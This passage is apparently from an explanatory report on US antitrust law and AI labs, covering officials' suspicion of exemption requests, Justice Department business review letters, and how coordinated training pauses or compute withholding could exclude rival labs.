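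American officials have been wary of a special antitrust exemption for AI companies. FTC chairman Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for one while also lobbying for regulation, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as a ruse.

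Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance. They suggested that labs describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the agreement. A favorable letter would reassure labs that the department didn't intend to challenge the agreement, but customers could still sue.

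The critics' suspicion is easier to justify if a slowdown lets the labs keep the compute they have reserved. Suppose four labs hold most of the available compute and agree to stop training for six months. If they keep the chips idle, a newcomer can't use the time to catch up, and the agreement shuts it out as effectively as an exclusive contract would. If they rent the chips to others, the newcomer may train the model they were worried about. Using the chips to serve customers avoids the waste but still leaves none for the newcomer.

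Labs and cloud providers could also enforce safety rules by withholding compute from a lab that broke them, an enforcement method that Sastry and colleagues mention. But if the cloud providers agreed to do this together, a court might see it as a boycott organised by companies that own or invest in the excluded lab's rivals. A government could impose the same ban by law without that conflict of interest.

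Under current American law, a lab that buys and uses most of the compute in a region takes less legal risk than two labs that agree to slow down. Without an exemption or clear guidance, a lab worried about careless rivals is therefore legally safer trying to outbuy them than negotiating with them.
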